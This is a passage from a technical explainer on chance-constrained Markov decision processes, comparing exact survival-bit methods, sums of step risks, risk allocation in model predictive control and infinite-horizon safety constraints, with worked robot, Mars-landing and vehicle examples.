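To derive this, we average the upper bounds that the prices λ₁ and λ₂ give on the reward, with weights 1 − p₂ and p₂. The average exceeds the mixture's reward by exactly this amount. For the robot it is (4/9) × (5/9) × 1.07 × 0.09, or about 0.024, even though the mixture is already optimal. One more run at 18.89, the price at which the two schedules tie, would give a value of 22 and show that no third policy is better.

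Since p₂(1 − p₂) is at most 1/4 and each step halves the interval, the possible error shrinks at least exponentially. In an example with a vehicle on a 50 × 50 grid and costs in the thousands, Schmid and colleagues needed 20 steps to guarantee an error of at most one millionth. Ono and colleagues suggest Brent's method, a root-finding procedure that usually converges faster than bisection.

Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, warn that recovering a policy from the right multipliers is in general no easier than solving the original problem. The difficulty arises here because the schedules tie at a multiplier of 18.89, and the recursion alone does not determine how often the robot should use each one. With one constraint, bisection avoids this difficulty by approaching the multiplier from both sides, but with several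 constraints there is no single interval to halve.

### Solving for the price and the values together

In 2024, Schmid and colleagues replaced bisection with two linear programs. The first treats the price as one more unknown. For the crashing robot, let Vₙ be the value of a running robot with n moves left. The program is to minimise

V₃ − 0.85λ

subject to λ ≥ 0, V₀ ≥ λ and, for n = 1, 2, 3,

Vₙ ≥ 1 + Vₙ₋₁,

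Vₙ ≥ 3 + 0.9Vₙ₋₁.

The inequalities keep each Vₙ at or above the value the Bellman equation requires, and the minimisation lowers V₃ to exactly that value. Because λ appears only linearly, it can be a variable in the same program. The solution is λ = 18.89 and V₃ = 22, with an objective of 5.94.

In larger problems, the first program gives the right λ but not always the right policy. Its objective includes only the value at the start, so the values of states that an optimal policy never visits can be too high. A bad action leading to such a state can then look as good as the best one. The second program keeps λ fixed and includes the values of all states in the objective, each with a positive weight, so none of them can be too high.

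Several policies may still be tied at that price. Schmid and colleagues find the lowest-cost and the safest of these policies by running two ordinary recursions restricted to the tied actions. If the lowest-cost policy is safe enough, it is optimal. Otherwise, the agent mixes the two in the proportion that meets the risk bound exactly. This solves finite problems exactly after a fixed number of computations, whereas the error bound in bisection only approaches zero.

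The 2024 paper also handles reach-avoid tasks, for which the survival bit needs three values:

- 0 means that the agent left the safe set before reaching the target.
- 1 means that it is still on its way and has been safe so far.
- 2 means that it has reached the target.

Once the value is 0 or 2, it never changes, and the agent collects the bonus only if it finishes with 2. Without hazards, the value 0 never occurs, so two values are again enough.

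Schmid and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle in a square area, with random errors in its position and steering. Each run had 15 steps, and the cost was the sum of the chosen speeds. They reduced the area to an 11 × 11 grid with 12 actions and estimated the transition probabilities from 400 random trials per state and action. They then tested the resulting policies on the original continuous system.

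| Task | Required success | Success on the grid | Success on the continuous system | Cost on the grid | Cost of the safest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay safe | 90% | 90.00% | 86.35% | 3.63 | 11.87 |
| Reach the target | 60% | 60.00% | 55.81% | 12.55 | 24.87 |
| Reach the target safely | 25% | 25.00% | 23.40% | 9.51 | 12.20 |

On the grid, every policy took exactly the permitted risk. For the first task, this cut the cost by more than two-thirds compared with the safest policy, which succeeded 94.70% of the time. The last task's required success rate is only 25% because even the safest policy succeeded just 26.82% of the time.

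On the continuous system, all three policies missed their requirement. A drop from 90% to 86.35% raises the failure rate from 10% to 13.65%, over a third more than the bound permits. The method is exact for the grid, and an optimal policy leaves no safety margin to absorb the error the grid introduces.

### What the method costs

The survival bit at most doubles the number of states, and the three-valued version at most triples it. The extra work for each price λ is smaller, because only the values for safe states with b = 1 must be recalculated. After a failure the agent maximises its remaining reward, so the values for b = 0 do not depend on λ and can be calculated once. For example, the slipping robot's values of 3 and 6 after a slip are the same whether λ is 23 or 2,300.

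Bisection requires one such calculation for each price on failure it tries. The linear programs avoid this repetition but are large. On the 11 × 11 grid, two values of the bit, 15 steps and 12 actions give about 44,000 inequalities. The algorithm took 391 seconds for each of the first two tasks and 579 seconds for the third on a desktop computer. Grontas and colleagues note that linear programs for constrained MDPs become hard to solve even for small sets of states and actions.

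Continuous states are the main obstacle. In their 2026 paper, Schmid and colleagues bound the safety lost to the grid, for a variant of the problem that counts only the cost of safe episodes. If the density of the next state changes at a rate of at most h as the present state moves, the loss over N steps is at most about

N × h × (volume of the safe set) × (diameter of a cell).

A designer can tighten the constraint by this amount to guarantee the original bound on the continuous system, but the guarantee can take a lot of computation. Halving the width of the cells halves the possible loss but multiplies the number of cells by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six. The bound on the loss is also very loose. For the 2024 vehicle it is far above 1, so it guarantees nothing, even though the measured loss was under five percentage points.

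The state in the 2026 variant must also include the cost so far, which gives 50 × 50 × 225 states. Solving it at one price took 80 to 110 seconds, so 20 bisection steps would take about half an hour.

The method also requires known transition probabilities, and the price it finds applies to only one initial state. A robot that starts with a single move and a bound of 0.15 can go fast without any penalty, so its price is 0 instead of 18.89. The agent must still keep its initial price for the whole episode, because the recursion assumes the same price on failure at every later step.

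### A lottery for a single mission

The optimal mixture for the crashing robot fails in 15% of episodes overall, but no single episode has a planned risk of 15%. In five cases out of nine, the draw selects a schedule with a 19% risk, and anyone who has seen the result knows this. It is hard to defend choosing the more dangerous plan at random for a single mission that people care about.

Ono and colleagues raise this objection themselves when discussing a simulated Mars landing. With a risk bound of 0.1%, the optimal mixture used a policy with a 0.016% risk of failure with probability 84.9%, and one with a 0.574% risk otherwise. They reply that an operator with 1,000 vehicles who needs 999 safe landings could send 849 to the first landing site and 151 to the other. For a single vehicle, they say, an observer who knows which policy was drawn may see a violation of the constraint, but for one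 who doesn't know, the probability of failure is still within the bound.

The reply works for the fleet, where the operator can assign the vehicles without a coin. It is weaker for the single lander. A deterministic policy can also end up in a high-risk state, but only through events in the world, whereas the operator adds the draw and could look at the result before launch. Keeping the result hidden does not make the more dangerous landing safer. If the bound must hold for the plan the lander carries out, the operator should restrict the problem to deterministic policies and accept the duality gap.

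*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* claims that this sacrifice is unnecessary. Its algorithm raises the price when the current policy is too risky and lowers it when the policy is safer than required, in ever smaller steps. The paper states that this process converges to a deterministic policy that is both optimal and within the bound. The proof assumes that the risks of the successive policies converge, but they may not converge at a tie. The crashing robot fits the paper's setting if it stays put and earns nothing after its third move, with a discount factor close to 1. As the price settles near the tie, the robot keeps switching between a schedule with a 19% risk and one with a 10% risk. Weighted by step size, it uses the riskier schedule 5/9 of the time, so the average over the search matches the mixture, but no single schedule achieves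 the same reward within the bound.

The benefit of randomizing between two policies varies widely. Ono and colleagues compared mixed and deterministic plans on 200 path-planning problems with randomly placed obstacles. Mixing reduced the cost in 37 of them, often only marginally. In another example, with a 2% bound on the failure probability, mixing shortened the expected path from 130.8 to 104.2, and the riskier of the two policies had a failure probability of 2.28%, not far above the bound. For the Mars landing, an operator with one lander would lose almost nothing by always flying the safer plan, because mixing shortened the expected drive to the science targets by only about 0.1%. Mixing also carried a 15.1% chance of flying a plan with nearly six times the permitted risk.

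## Replacing the joint constraint by a sum of step risks

The exact method counts a failed episode only once, however long the agent stays outside the safe set, so it needs a survival bit to record whether the agent has already failed. Ono and colleagues count every unsafe step, which makes the bit unnecessary. They first presented the idea in *Joint chance-constrained dynamic programming* (2012), eleven years before the exact method appeared. A policy found this way always satisfies the joint constraint, but it may take less risk than the constraint allows and earn less reward as a result.

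### A penalty for every unsafe step

Let I(s) be 1 if the state s is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. By Boole's inequality, the failure probability is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so Ono and colleagues replace the joint constraint with

E[I(s₁) + I(s₂) + … + I(s_T)] ≤ δ.

This is a limit on an expected sum of one-step costs, which turns the problem into a constrained MDP with a single constraint. A penalty of λ for each unsafe step then fits into an ordinary Bellman equation:

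J_T(s) = −λI(s),

Jₜ(s) = −λI(s) + maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Jₜ₊₁(s′) ].

A robot that crashes incurs a penalty of λ after the move on which it crashes and again after every later move. With λ = 9, the total penalty is 27 for a crash on the first move and 9 for a crash on the last. The values for a robot that is still running are as follows.

| Moves left | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 2.1 |
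| 2 | 1 + 2.1 = 3.1 | 3 + 0.9 × 2.1 − 0.1 × 18 = 3.09 |
| 3 | 1 + 3.1 = 4.1 | 3 + 0.9 × 3.1 − 0.1 × 27 = 3.09 |

The robot therefore chooses slow-slow-fast.

The algorithm must also check whether the resulting policy π meets the limit. Ono and colleagues call the expected number of unsafe steps from the present state on the risk-to-go. If we write it as ρₜ(s), it satisfies

ρ_T(s) = I(s),

ρₜ(s) = I(s) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, πₜ(s)) ρₜ₊₁(s′).

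The execution risk described earlier counts only the first violation, while the risk-to-go counts every unsafe step. In the schedule slow-fast-fast, a robot that has crashed by the end of the second move has a risk-to-go of 2, because it is unsafe then and after the third move. A robot still running at that point has a risk-to-go of 0.1. The risk-to-go before the second move is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.29. The slow first move doesn't change it, so the risk-to-go at the start is also 0.29, while the true failure probability is 0.19.

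### Searching for the penalty

The algorithm first makes the same two checks as the exact method, with risk-to-go in place of the true failure probability. If neither check settles the problem, it uses Brent's method to narrow an interval of penalties from λ_L, whose policy exceeds the risk limit, to λ_U, whose policy meets it. Ono and colleagues found that the search typically takes 10 to 30 runs of the recursion.

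The search ends when (λ_U − λ_L)(δ − ρ_U) falls below a chosen tolerance, where ρ_U is the risk-to-go of the policy at λ_U. The algorithm then returns that policy, which is deterministic, and does not mix two policies to use up the remaining permitted risk.

We can bound the loss of reward with an argument from the previous section. Let R_U be the expected reward of the policy at λ_U. That policy maximises reward minus λ_U times risk-to-go, so any other policy with reward R and risk-to-go ρ has

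R − λ_Uρ ≤ R_U − λ_Uρ_U.

If ρ is at most δ, then R − R_U ≤ λ_U(δ − ρ_U). The loss is at most the penalty per unit of risk, λ_U, times the unused risk, δ − ρ_U. Ono and colleagues derive a second bound from the policy at λ_L and take the smaller of the two. Both bounds compare the policy with the best one under the limit on the sum, so they don't include any reward lost by replacing the joint constraint with the sum.

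### Path planning and a Mars landing

In the first experiment, a vehicle crosses a 100 × 100 grid with rectangular obstacles in 50 steps. Each step has a random error, and the cost depends almost entirely on whether the vehicle reaches its goal, with a tiny penalty for distance. Tightening the risk bound from 1% to 0.01% lengthened the planned path by about 6%, from 82.6 to 87.2 units, averaged over 100 random maps for each bound. On one map, Ono and colleagues simulated each policy 10,000 times to estimate its true failure rate.

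| Risk bound | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-to-go | 8.70% | 0.95% | 0.09% |
| Failure rate in simulation | 8.05% | 0.81% | 0.06% |

The table shows two kinds of unused risk. The gap between the bound and the risk-to-go arises because the algorithm returns a single policy and stops searching once it is within a tolerance. The gap between the risk-to-go and the failure rate comes from Boole's inequality, along with random error in the simulation. That error matters most in the last column, where 0.06% means six failures in 10,000 runs.

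The Mars experiment uses images of a real site, divided into four million cells of one square metre. The lander corrects its predicted landing point by up to 3,000 metres in the first stage, 20 in the second and 6 in the third, with a random error after each correction. The cost is the distance the rover must then drive to visit a set of science targets.

| Risk bound | Risk-to-go | Expected drive | Largest possible loss |
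|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 637.81 m | 0.07 m |
| 0.1% | 0.0160% | 644.82 m | 0.67 m |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 645.54 m | 0.005 m |

With a bound of 0.1%, the policy's risk-to-go is 0.0160%, less than a sixth of the permitted risk. Boole's inequality cannot be the reason for this gap, because the algorithm limits the risk-to-go itself. Any loss from the inequality would make the true failure probability lower than 0.0160%.

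The cause is a jump in the risk curve at a λ of about 800, where the best landing point moves from near one science target to near another, which has fewer obstacles but requires a longer drive. The riskier plan in the mixture from the previous section, with a risk of 0.574%, lies on the other side of this jump. No value of λ gives a risk near 0.1%, so the algorithm returns the plan on the safer side. A longer search would not reduce the resulting loss, but it is small, because λ_U is 801 and 801 × (0.001 − 0.00016) is about 0.67 metres.

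In 40 runs with randomly placed science targets, the algorithm took 188 seconds on average. Ono and colleagues also applied it to a Moon landing with a 10% risk bound, to test the benefit of a longer flight. Taking up to 100 days for the transfer instead of 10 allowed a steeper descent, which shrank the area where the lander might land and cut the expected drive from 676.5 to 648.5 metres.

To check their bound on the loss, they simplified the Mars problem to a single stage and compared the algorithm with an exhaustive search over all four million landing points. The loss stayed within the bound in all 100 trials and was zero in 24. But with one stage the sum has only one term and Boole's inequality is exact, so the comparison tests the search for λ but not the loss from adding up risks over several steps.

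### When the sum is close to the true risk

Ono and colleagues argue that the sum of step risks overstates the joint risk only slightly in practice. If failures at different steps are independent and their probabilities add up to δ, the joint risk falls short of δ by at most the sum, over all pairs of steps, of the probability that both steps fail. That sum is at most δ²/2, regardless of the number of steps. For δ = 10%, this is half a percentage point, and for δ = 1% it is 0.005 percentage points.

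The path-planning results fit this argument. With a risk-to-go of 8.70%, independent failures would give a joint risk of about 8.3%, and the simulated joint risk of 8.05% differs from that by no more than random error. Dividing 8.70 by 8.05 gives an average of about 1.08 unsafe steps per failed run, so violations were almost always brief.

The failures were brief partly because of how the model treats obstacles. The vehicle's next position is its current position plus its move and a random error, even when it is inside an obstacle, so it can drive through. A real rover that got stuck on a rock halfway through its run would be unsafe for about 25 more steps. If all failures were of this kind, a 10% limit on the sum of step risks would allow a failure probability of only about 0.4%.

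### Lasting failures

The crashing robot suffers from the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose δ = 0.15. The robot may choose slow-fast-fast with probability p and slow-slow-fast otherwise, and the limit on the sum requires

0.29p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.15,

so p is about 0.26. The expected reward is about 5.45, compared with about 5.94 for the exact method, and the true failure probability is only 12.4%. Since the algorithm of Ono and colleagues returns a single policy, its robot would always choose slow-slow-fast and earn 5. About half of its shortfall from 5.94 therefore comes from not mixing and half from the overcounting.

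With δ = 0.2, slow-fast-fast alone satisfies the joint constraint, since its risk is 0.19. But its step risks sum to 0.29, which rules it out under the sum constraint, so a robot restricted to single schedules earns 5 instead of 6.7. For this robot, the sum is exact if we count only the crash itself, as in the section on expected costs. If the robot could return to its safe set, we would need the survival bit to make the sum exact.

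Overcounting can also reverse the order of two policies by risk. In a three-step example from Schmid and colleagues, one policy fails at the first step with probability 0.1 and then stays unsafe, while another fails only at the last step, with probability 0.2. Their expected numbers of unsafe steps are 0.3 and 0.2. If the two policies have equal costs, any positive penalty makes the recursion choose the one that is twice as likely to fail. If these are the only policies and the bound is 15%, the algorithm reports that no solution exists, although the safer policy has a risk of 10%.

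Now suppose the safer policy also earns 1 more. The recursion selects the safer policy when λ is below 10 and the more dangerous one when λ is above 10. Raising λ, the penalty for unsafe steps, past 10 therefore doubles the true failure probability, even though risk-to-go never rises with λ.

Schmid and colleagues compared the two methods on a vehicle whose lowest-cost states lay inside the unsafe area. With a required safety of 60%, the sum gave a policy with a cost of 5,822, and the exact method gave one with a cost of 4,122. They also tried a compromise that still penalizes every unsafe step but adjusts λ according to the measured true safety of each policy. At a required safety of 10%, the costs were 4,113 for the sum, 3,330 for the compromise and 1,522 for the exact method. Most of the sum's extra cost there came from the penalty, which leads to the wrong kind of policy even when risk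 is measured accurately. In another layout, with a true safety of 90%, the compromise cost about 4% more than the exact method (7,580 versus 7,260).

In Schmid and colleagues' fishing example, the stock must stay above 13 units for all 100 steps with a probability of at least 75%. Below that level the fish almost never recover, so a collapse halfway through is counted about 50 times in the sum. A 25% limit on the sum would therefore permit such a collapse with a probability of only about 0.5%, and they found that no policy could meet the limit. The catch was 121.69 units with the compromise and 130.13 with the exact method, and both kept the stock above 13 units throughout with a probability of 75%.

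### Finer time steps

The sum also depends on how often the planner checks for a violation. Suppose a vehicle has a 1% chance of cutting through an obstacle, and doing so would take one second. With ten checks per second, the sum is about 10%, and with a hundred it is about 100%. With one check every two seconds, the planner would miss about half of the collisions and the sum would be about 0.5%, below the true risk. Frey, Steiner and How (2020), in *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling*, identify both the overestimate and the underestimate. They divide time into intervals and add up the probability, for each interval, that the vehicle first enters an obstacle during it. Their estimate approaches the true probability as the intervals get shorter.

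This explains why *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) describes the method based on Boole's inequality as becoming more conservative as the number of time steps increases. Dividing the same journey into more steps makes neighbouring steps more alike, so a single collision spans more of them. Adding steps by lengthening a journey with independent risks does not have this effect.

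Summing the step risks no longer saves much work when the problem is small enough for dynamic programming. Schmid and colleagues found that solving with the exact joint constraint was slightly faster, because penalizing every unsafe step makes the values of unsafe states change whenever λ changes. The sum is still useful for planners that cannot run a Bellman recursion.

### Dividing the risk among the steps

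Model predictive controllers often deal with several continuous state variables, for which a table of values would be far too large. They also have trouble evaluating a joint constraint, because the probability of staying safe at every step is an integral over all the steps together. Boole's inequality replaces this with separate constraints whose bounds δₜ add up to δ. For a linear system with Gaussian noise, each of these constraints becomes a safety margin. If the position at step t has standard deviation σₜ and must stay below g, the planned position must stay below

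g − z(δₜ)σₜ,

where a standard normal variable exceeds z(δₜ) with probability δₜ. For δₜ = 2.5%, z is 1.96.

The simplest choice is to give every step the same share, but this can leave allowed risk unused. If a 10% bound is split equally over three steps, the slipping robot cannot make any fast move on a fixed schedule, so it earns 3. If one step receives the whole 10%, the robot can make one fast move and earn 5. In *An Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, Ono and Williams (2008) optimise the shares together with the plan, an approach called risk allocation, and test it on depth planning for an underwater vehicle.

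For example, a car passes one wall on a straight road and another at a corner. Its position error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one metre at each wall, and the total collision risk is bounded at 5%. Splitting that risk equally requires a margin of 1.96 metres at both walls. If the best route runs three metres from the first wall anyway, the risk there is only about 0.13%. The remaining 4.87% can go to the corner, where the margin falls to 1.66 metres and the car can take a shorter line.

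Later that year, Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, turned this into a fast algorithm for linear systems with Gaussian noise. It starts with equal shares and repeats the following steps:

- Find the best plan for the current shares.
- Lower the share of each constraint that does not restrict the plan, moving it part of the way towards the risk that the plan takes there.
- Divide the freed risk equally among the constraints that do restrict the plan.

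In the car example, suppose the algorithm moves the first wall's share 30% of the way in each round. In the first round, the share falls from 2.5% to about 1.79%, the corner's rises to about 3.21%, and the corner margin shrinks to 1.85 metres. Later rounds shrink it further.

No round can make the plan worse, since the old plan still satisfies the new constraints. Ono and Williams also prove that finding the best shares of risk is a convex problem if the cost is convex and δ is at most 50%. Their algorithm can still miss the optimum. It stops when every constraint restricts the plan, since no spare risk is left to move, but a different division of the risk might be better.

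They tested it on 237 random ten-step problems with a bound of 5%. Particle control, one of the alternatives, plans against a sample of simulated disturbances. Ellipsoidal relaxation replaces the joint constraint with a much stricter condition that is easy to check.

| Method | Average cost | Computing time | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative risk allocation | 0.0906 | 0.33 s | 3.78% |
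| Particle control | 0.0959 | 212.2 s | 2.81% |
| Ellipsoidal relaxation | 0.3502 | 0.05 s | below 0.001% |

Risk allocation still left 1.22 percentage points of the permitted risk unused. If failures at different steps were independent, summing their risks would account for only about 0.12 of those points. The position errors in this test accumulate from step to step, so one bad disturbance can cause several violations in a row. Some steps may also have been allocated more risk than they used.

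Dynamic programming with a single penalty λ needs no separate search for each step's share of the allowed risk, because the step risks of the resulting policy are those shares. The shares can also depend on what happens along the way, whereas Ono and Williams fix the control sequence and its shares before the first move.

Equal shares are still used because they are convenient. Grosso, Ocampo-Martínez and colleagues use them to control drinking-water networks with uncertain demand. *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds* (2026) divides one part of its risk budget equally, at some loss, to avoid an extra variable for each step and keep its subproblems convex. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) instead optimises the shares while controlling both the average path and the spread around it, and *Stochastic Model Predictive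 Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) adjusts them during operation.

Risk allocation does not require Gaussian noise. *Stochastic model predictive control with joint chance constraints* combines it with the Cantelli–Chebyshev inequality, which needs only the mean and variance of the noise but gives a wider margin. For a risk share of 2.5%, the margin is about 6.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.96 for Gaussian noise.

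Even the best shares cannot correct for overlapping violations, because they must still add up to δ. Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard (2019), in *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises*, avoid the sum by rewriting correlated Gaussian noise as a combination of independent components. They choose an interval for each component so that the original constraints hold whenever every component stays inside its interval. Because the components are independent, the probability that they all stay inside is exactly the product of their individual probabilities. The method is still conservative, since the system may be safe when a component leaves its interval, but it was less conservative than Boole's inequality in both of their control examples.

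## Tasks with no fixed end: one constraint for ever, or one renewed at every state

The methods so far assume an episode that ends after a known number of steps. A thermostat or a warehouse robot may run for years with no planned end, and limiting the probability that it ever fails can then be impossible.

### When staying safe for ever is possible

If every step from a safe state carries a failure probability of at least p > 0, whatever the agent does, it will eventually fail with certainty, and no risk bound below 100% is feasible. Even with p = 0.001, at least half of all episodes have failed after 693 steps. A vehicle in a bounded area faces this problem if it is disturbed by Gaussian noise of constant strength, because each step has some probability of a gust strong enough to push it out from anywhere in the area.

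The agent therefore needs a part of the safe set where it can stay without risk. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) calls a set of states absorbing if the process, once inside, stays there with probability 1. According to *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), if the safe set is closed and bounded, the probability of staying safe for ever is zero from every state exactly when the safe set contains no absorbing set. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion for processes with a choice of actions.

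*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) gives a short proof that, under a fixed policy, if there is any chance of staying safe for ever from one state, there is some state from which it is certain. Let V(s) be the probability of staying safe for ever from state s, and suppose its largest value, m, is above zero. At any state where V = m, V is the average of its values at the next state, with unsafe states counted as 0. None of those values exceeds m, so their average can equal m only if the next state also has V = m with probability 1. The process therefore never leaves the states where V = m. These states are all safe, so m = 1.

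The crashing robot can stay safe for ever by always moving slowly, but only because a slow move has a risk of exactly zero. If a slow move crashed the robot once in a million times, the probability of a crash within three moves would be at most three in a million, but the probability of an eventual crash would rise from 0 to 1. For this reason, *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* warns that error bounds for approximate models over a finite horizon do not carry over to an infinite one. Test data cannot show that the risk is exactly zero, since no finite number of safe trials rules out a risk of one in a billion.

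### One constraint over the whole future

Cordiano, He and De Schutter, in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, keep a single joint constraint that covers the entire future:

P(sₜ ∈ S for all t = 1, 2, 3, …) ≥ 1 − δ.

The exact method for finite episodes pays the agent a bonus if its survival bit b is still 1 at the end. Without an end, there is no moment at which to pay it. Cordiano and colleagues instead add a second bit that marks the first violation:

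mₜ₊₁ = bₜ − bₜ₊₁.

This mark is 1 at the step where the survival bit drops from 1 to 0, and 0 at every other step. As in the section on expected costs, the expected sum of the marks is exactly the probability of ever failing, so the constraint becomes

E[m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …] ≤ δ.

The agent can then pay a price λ for failure at the moment it happens. Since the rewards are discounted and the failure probability is not, the state also includes the current discount weight φ, which starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of γ at each step. Let J(s, φ) be the largest value available to an agent that has not yet failed, and W(s, φ) the largest value available to one that has. In terms of rewards, the Bellman equation is

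J(s, φ) = maxₐ [ φ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′, γφ) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) (W(s′, γφ) − λ) ],

where the first sum runs over the safe successors and the second over the unsafe ones. After a failure the constraint no longer matters, so W is just φ times the value of the ordinary discounted problem.

To see what the discount weight does, let the crashing robot run for ever with γ = 0.9. Moving slowly for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose all later moves will be slow, and compare the two speeds for the present move. Going fast earns an extra 2φ. With probability 0.1 it also costs the robot the price λ and a future worth 9φ. The net gain is

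2φ − 0.1 × 9φ − 0.1λ = 1.1φ − 0.1λ,

which is positive as long as φ is above λ/11. At any price between 9.9 and 11, the robot makes its first move fast and all later moves slow. It earns 3 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 11.1 and crashes in exactly 10% of episodes, so this is the best policy for δ = 0.1.

With only three moves, the same robot took its risks as late as possible, because a late crash left little reward to lose. Here a running robot always has infinitely many moves left, so waiting does not reduce the share of its value that a crash destroys. Discounting also makes the extra reward worth less the longer the robot waits, so it takes its risk at once. Its physical state is "running" before both its first and second moves, so it needs φ or a clock to switch from fast to slow.

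### How fast the risk has to fall

A policy meets the constraint exactly when its probabilities of a first violation at step 1, step 2 and so on add up to at most δ. Cordiano and colleagues describe this as a requirement that these probabilities fall to zero fast enough, but the speed at which they fall does not determine whether their sum is at most δ. If the crashing robot always goes fast, these probabilities are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, which fall exponentially but add up to 1.

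It is more informative to look at hₜ, the probability of a violation at step t given that there has been none so far. The probability of staying safe for ever is the product

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…,

which is above zero only if the hₜ have a finite sum. Risks of 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on add up to 10%, so they keep the failure probability below 10%. Risks of 0.1/t also fall towards zero, but their sum is infinite and failure is certain, although it takes about 530 steps for half of all episodes to fail.

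Shen and colleagues state that unbounded noise makes it impossible to guarantee any given level of safety over an infinite time. This is true of a bounded safe set and noise of constant strength. Cordiano and colleagues show that it is not true in general, because the noise may die down as the system settles. Suppose that a controller brings the average squared distance from a target down to at most cρᵗ times its initial value D² after t steps, with ρ below 1, and that every unsafe state has a squared distance of at least a. By Markov's inequality, the probability of being unsafe at step t is at most cρᵗD²/a. Adding these up over all steps gives

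P(any violation) ≤ cD²/(a(1 − ρ)).

With c = 1, ρ = 0.5 and unsafe states at least 10 metres from the target, the bound is D²/50, so a system that starts within about 2.2 metres of its target has at most a 10% chance of ever failing, even if the noise has no upper limit. This can hold when the noise is proportional to the distance from the target, but it does not hold for a steady wind with random gusts.

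*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (Yan, Goulart and Cannon, 2018) considers systems whose noise never dies down and limits the discounted sum of the probabilities of violation at each step. A constant risk per step has a finite discounted sum, so the constraint can be feasible even if the noise is unbounded. The paper uses Chebyshev's inequality to obtain a problem that a controller can solve online. But like any discounted count of violations, the constraint almost ignores failures in the distant future.

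### Searching for the price

Cordiano and colleagues find λ by dual ascent. Starting from λ = 0, their algorithm repeats two steps:

- Find the best policy at the current price.
- Add α × (the policy's failure probability − δ) to the price, or set the price to 0 if the result would be negative.

The step sizes α must shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on. The Lagrange multiplier then converges to its optimal value. If no policy can meet the bound from the chosen starting state, the multiplier grows without limit, so the search also tests feasibility.

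As the section on the exact method showed, this search can keep switching between two policies that tie, although Cordiano and colleagues state that it ends with a single deterministic policy that is optimal and within the bound. The last step of their proof has a gap. Adding up all the multiplier updates shows that the average failure probability of the successive policies, weighted by step size, is at most δ in the limit. They then apply the Stolz–Cesàro theorem, by which the weighted averages of a convergent sequence converge to the same limit as the sequence, but they do not show that the failure probabilities converge. They do mix two policies in an earlier proof, which shows that the best multiplier gives the optimal value.

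Continuous noise can make randomized policies unnecessary. Suppose a vehicle should take a short, risky road in 30% of episodes and a long, safe one otherwise. If noise scatters the vehicle sideways before it reaches the fork, a deterministic policy can produce this split by taking the risky road whenever the vehicle's position is in the leftmost 30% of its distribution. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018) prove a general theorem in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*. They call an MDP atomless if no single state has a positive probability, either as the initial state or after any move. For every policy in an atomless MDP with discounted rewards and costs, some stationary deterministic policy has exactly the same expected totals.

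This does not fully justify the convergence claim. The failure count in the infinite constraint is not discounted, so the theorem applies only if the process also meets its alternative condition, which requires it to stop after a limited time on average. Cordiano and colleagues also fix the initial state, so it has probability 1 and no noise acts before the first move. The agent may therefore still need to randomize that move. Schmid and colleagues give a one-step problem in which tossing a fair coin between two actions is the only optimal policy. Even where a good deterministic policy exists, the search may miss it. If each road's cost is the same from every position at the fork, the two roads tie at the same price for all positions, and nothing in the algorithm makes it choose the risky road in exactly 30% of them.

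### A simulated vehicle

For continuous states, Cordiano and colleagues train one neural network to approximate J for a range of Lagrange multipliers and another to approximate W. These networks can represent only continuous functions, so they assume that the next state has zero probability of landing on the boundary of the safe set. The assumption can fail if noise does not affect every part of the state. For example, a position that changes by exactly the current speed can land on the boundary with certainty, and the chance constraint on such a component becomes a hard constraint.

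They tested the method on a vehicle that moves 0.8 units per step and chooses only its direction. A wide rectangular obstacle lies between the vehicle's starting point and its target, and the vehicle may hit it with probability at most 10%. The noise is limited to 0.3 units in each direction, so the vehicle can circle near the target for ever without risk, which makes the infinite constraint feasible. They compared the learned controller with an MPC controller that plans six steps ahead and avoids the obstacle in 25 sampled noise sequences.

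| | Learned controller | MPC controller |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that hit the obstacle | 4.5% | 17% |
| Average cost | 528.3 | 672.0 |
| Computing time per step | 0.01 s | 2.94 s |

The paper attributes the lower cost to the learned controller's behaviour after a collision, when it ignores the obstacle and takes the shortest route. But only 4.5% of its runs included a collision, and even if those runs had cost nothing, they would explain only about a fifth of the difference. The MPC controller had other handicaps, including a short planning horizon, an intermediate target added by hand, and a 10-second limit per step that often cut its calculations short near the obstacle. The learned policy is also not optimal, because the shortest route leads through the obstacle and the best mixture would collide in the full 10% of runs allowed, not 4.5%.

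The learned controller kept its failure rate within the 10% bound from 168 of the 185 starting points on a grid. The rate was between 10% and 20% from 11 points and higher from the other 6, reaching 71% at worst. Cordiano and colleagues suggest that more training data near the obstacle would reduce these errors. Although the formulation is exact, the trained controller so far breaks the bound from about one starting point in eleven.

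### A constraint renewed at every safe state

Shen and colleagues give up on the infinite guarantee. From every safe state, their agent must stay safe for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − δ:

P(sₖ₊₁, …, sₖ₊ₜ₋₁, sₖ₊_T ∈ S | sₖ = s) ≥ 1 − δ for every safe state s.

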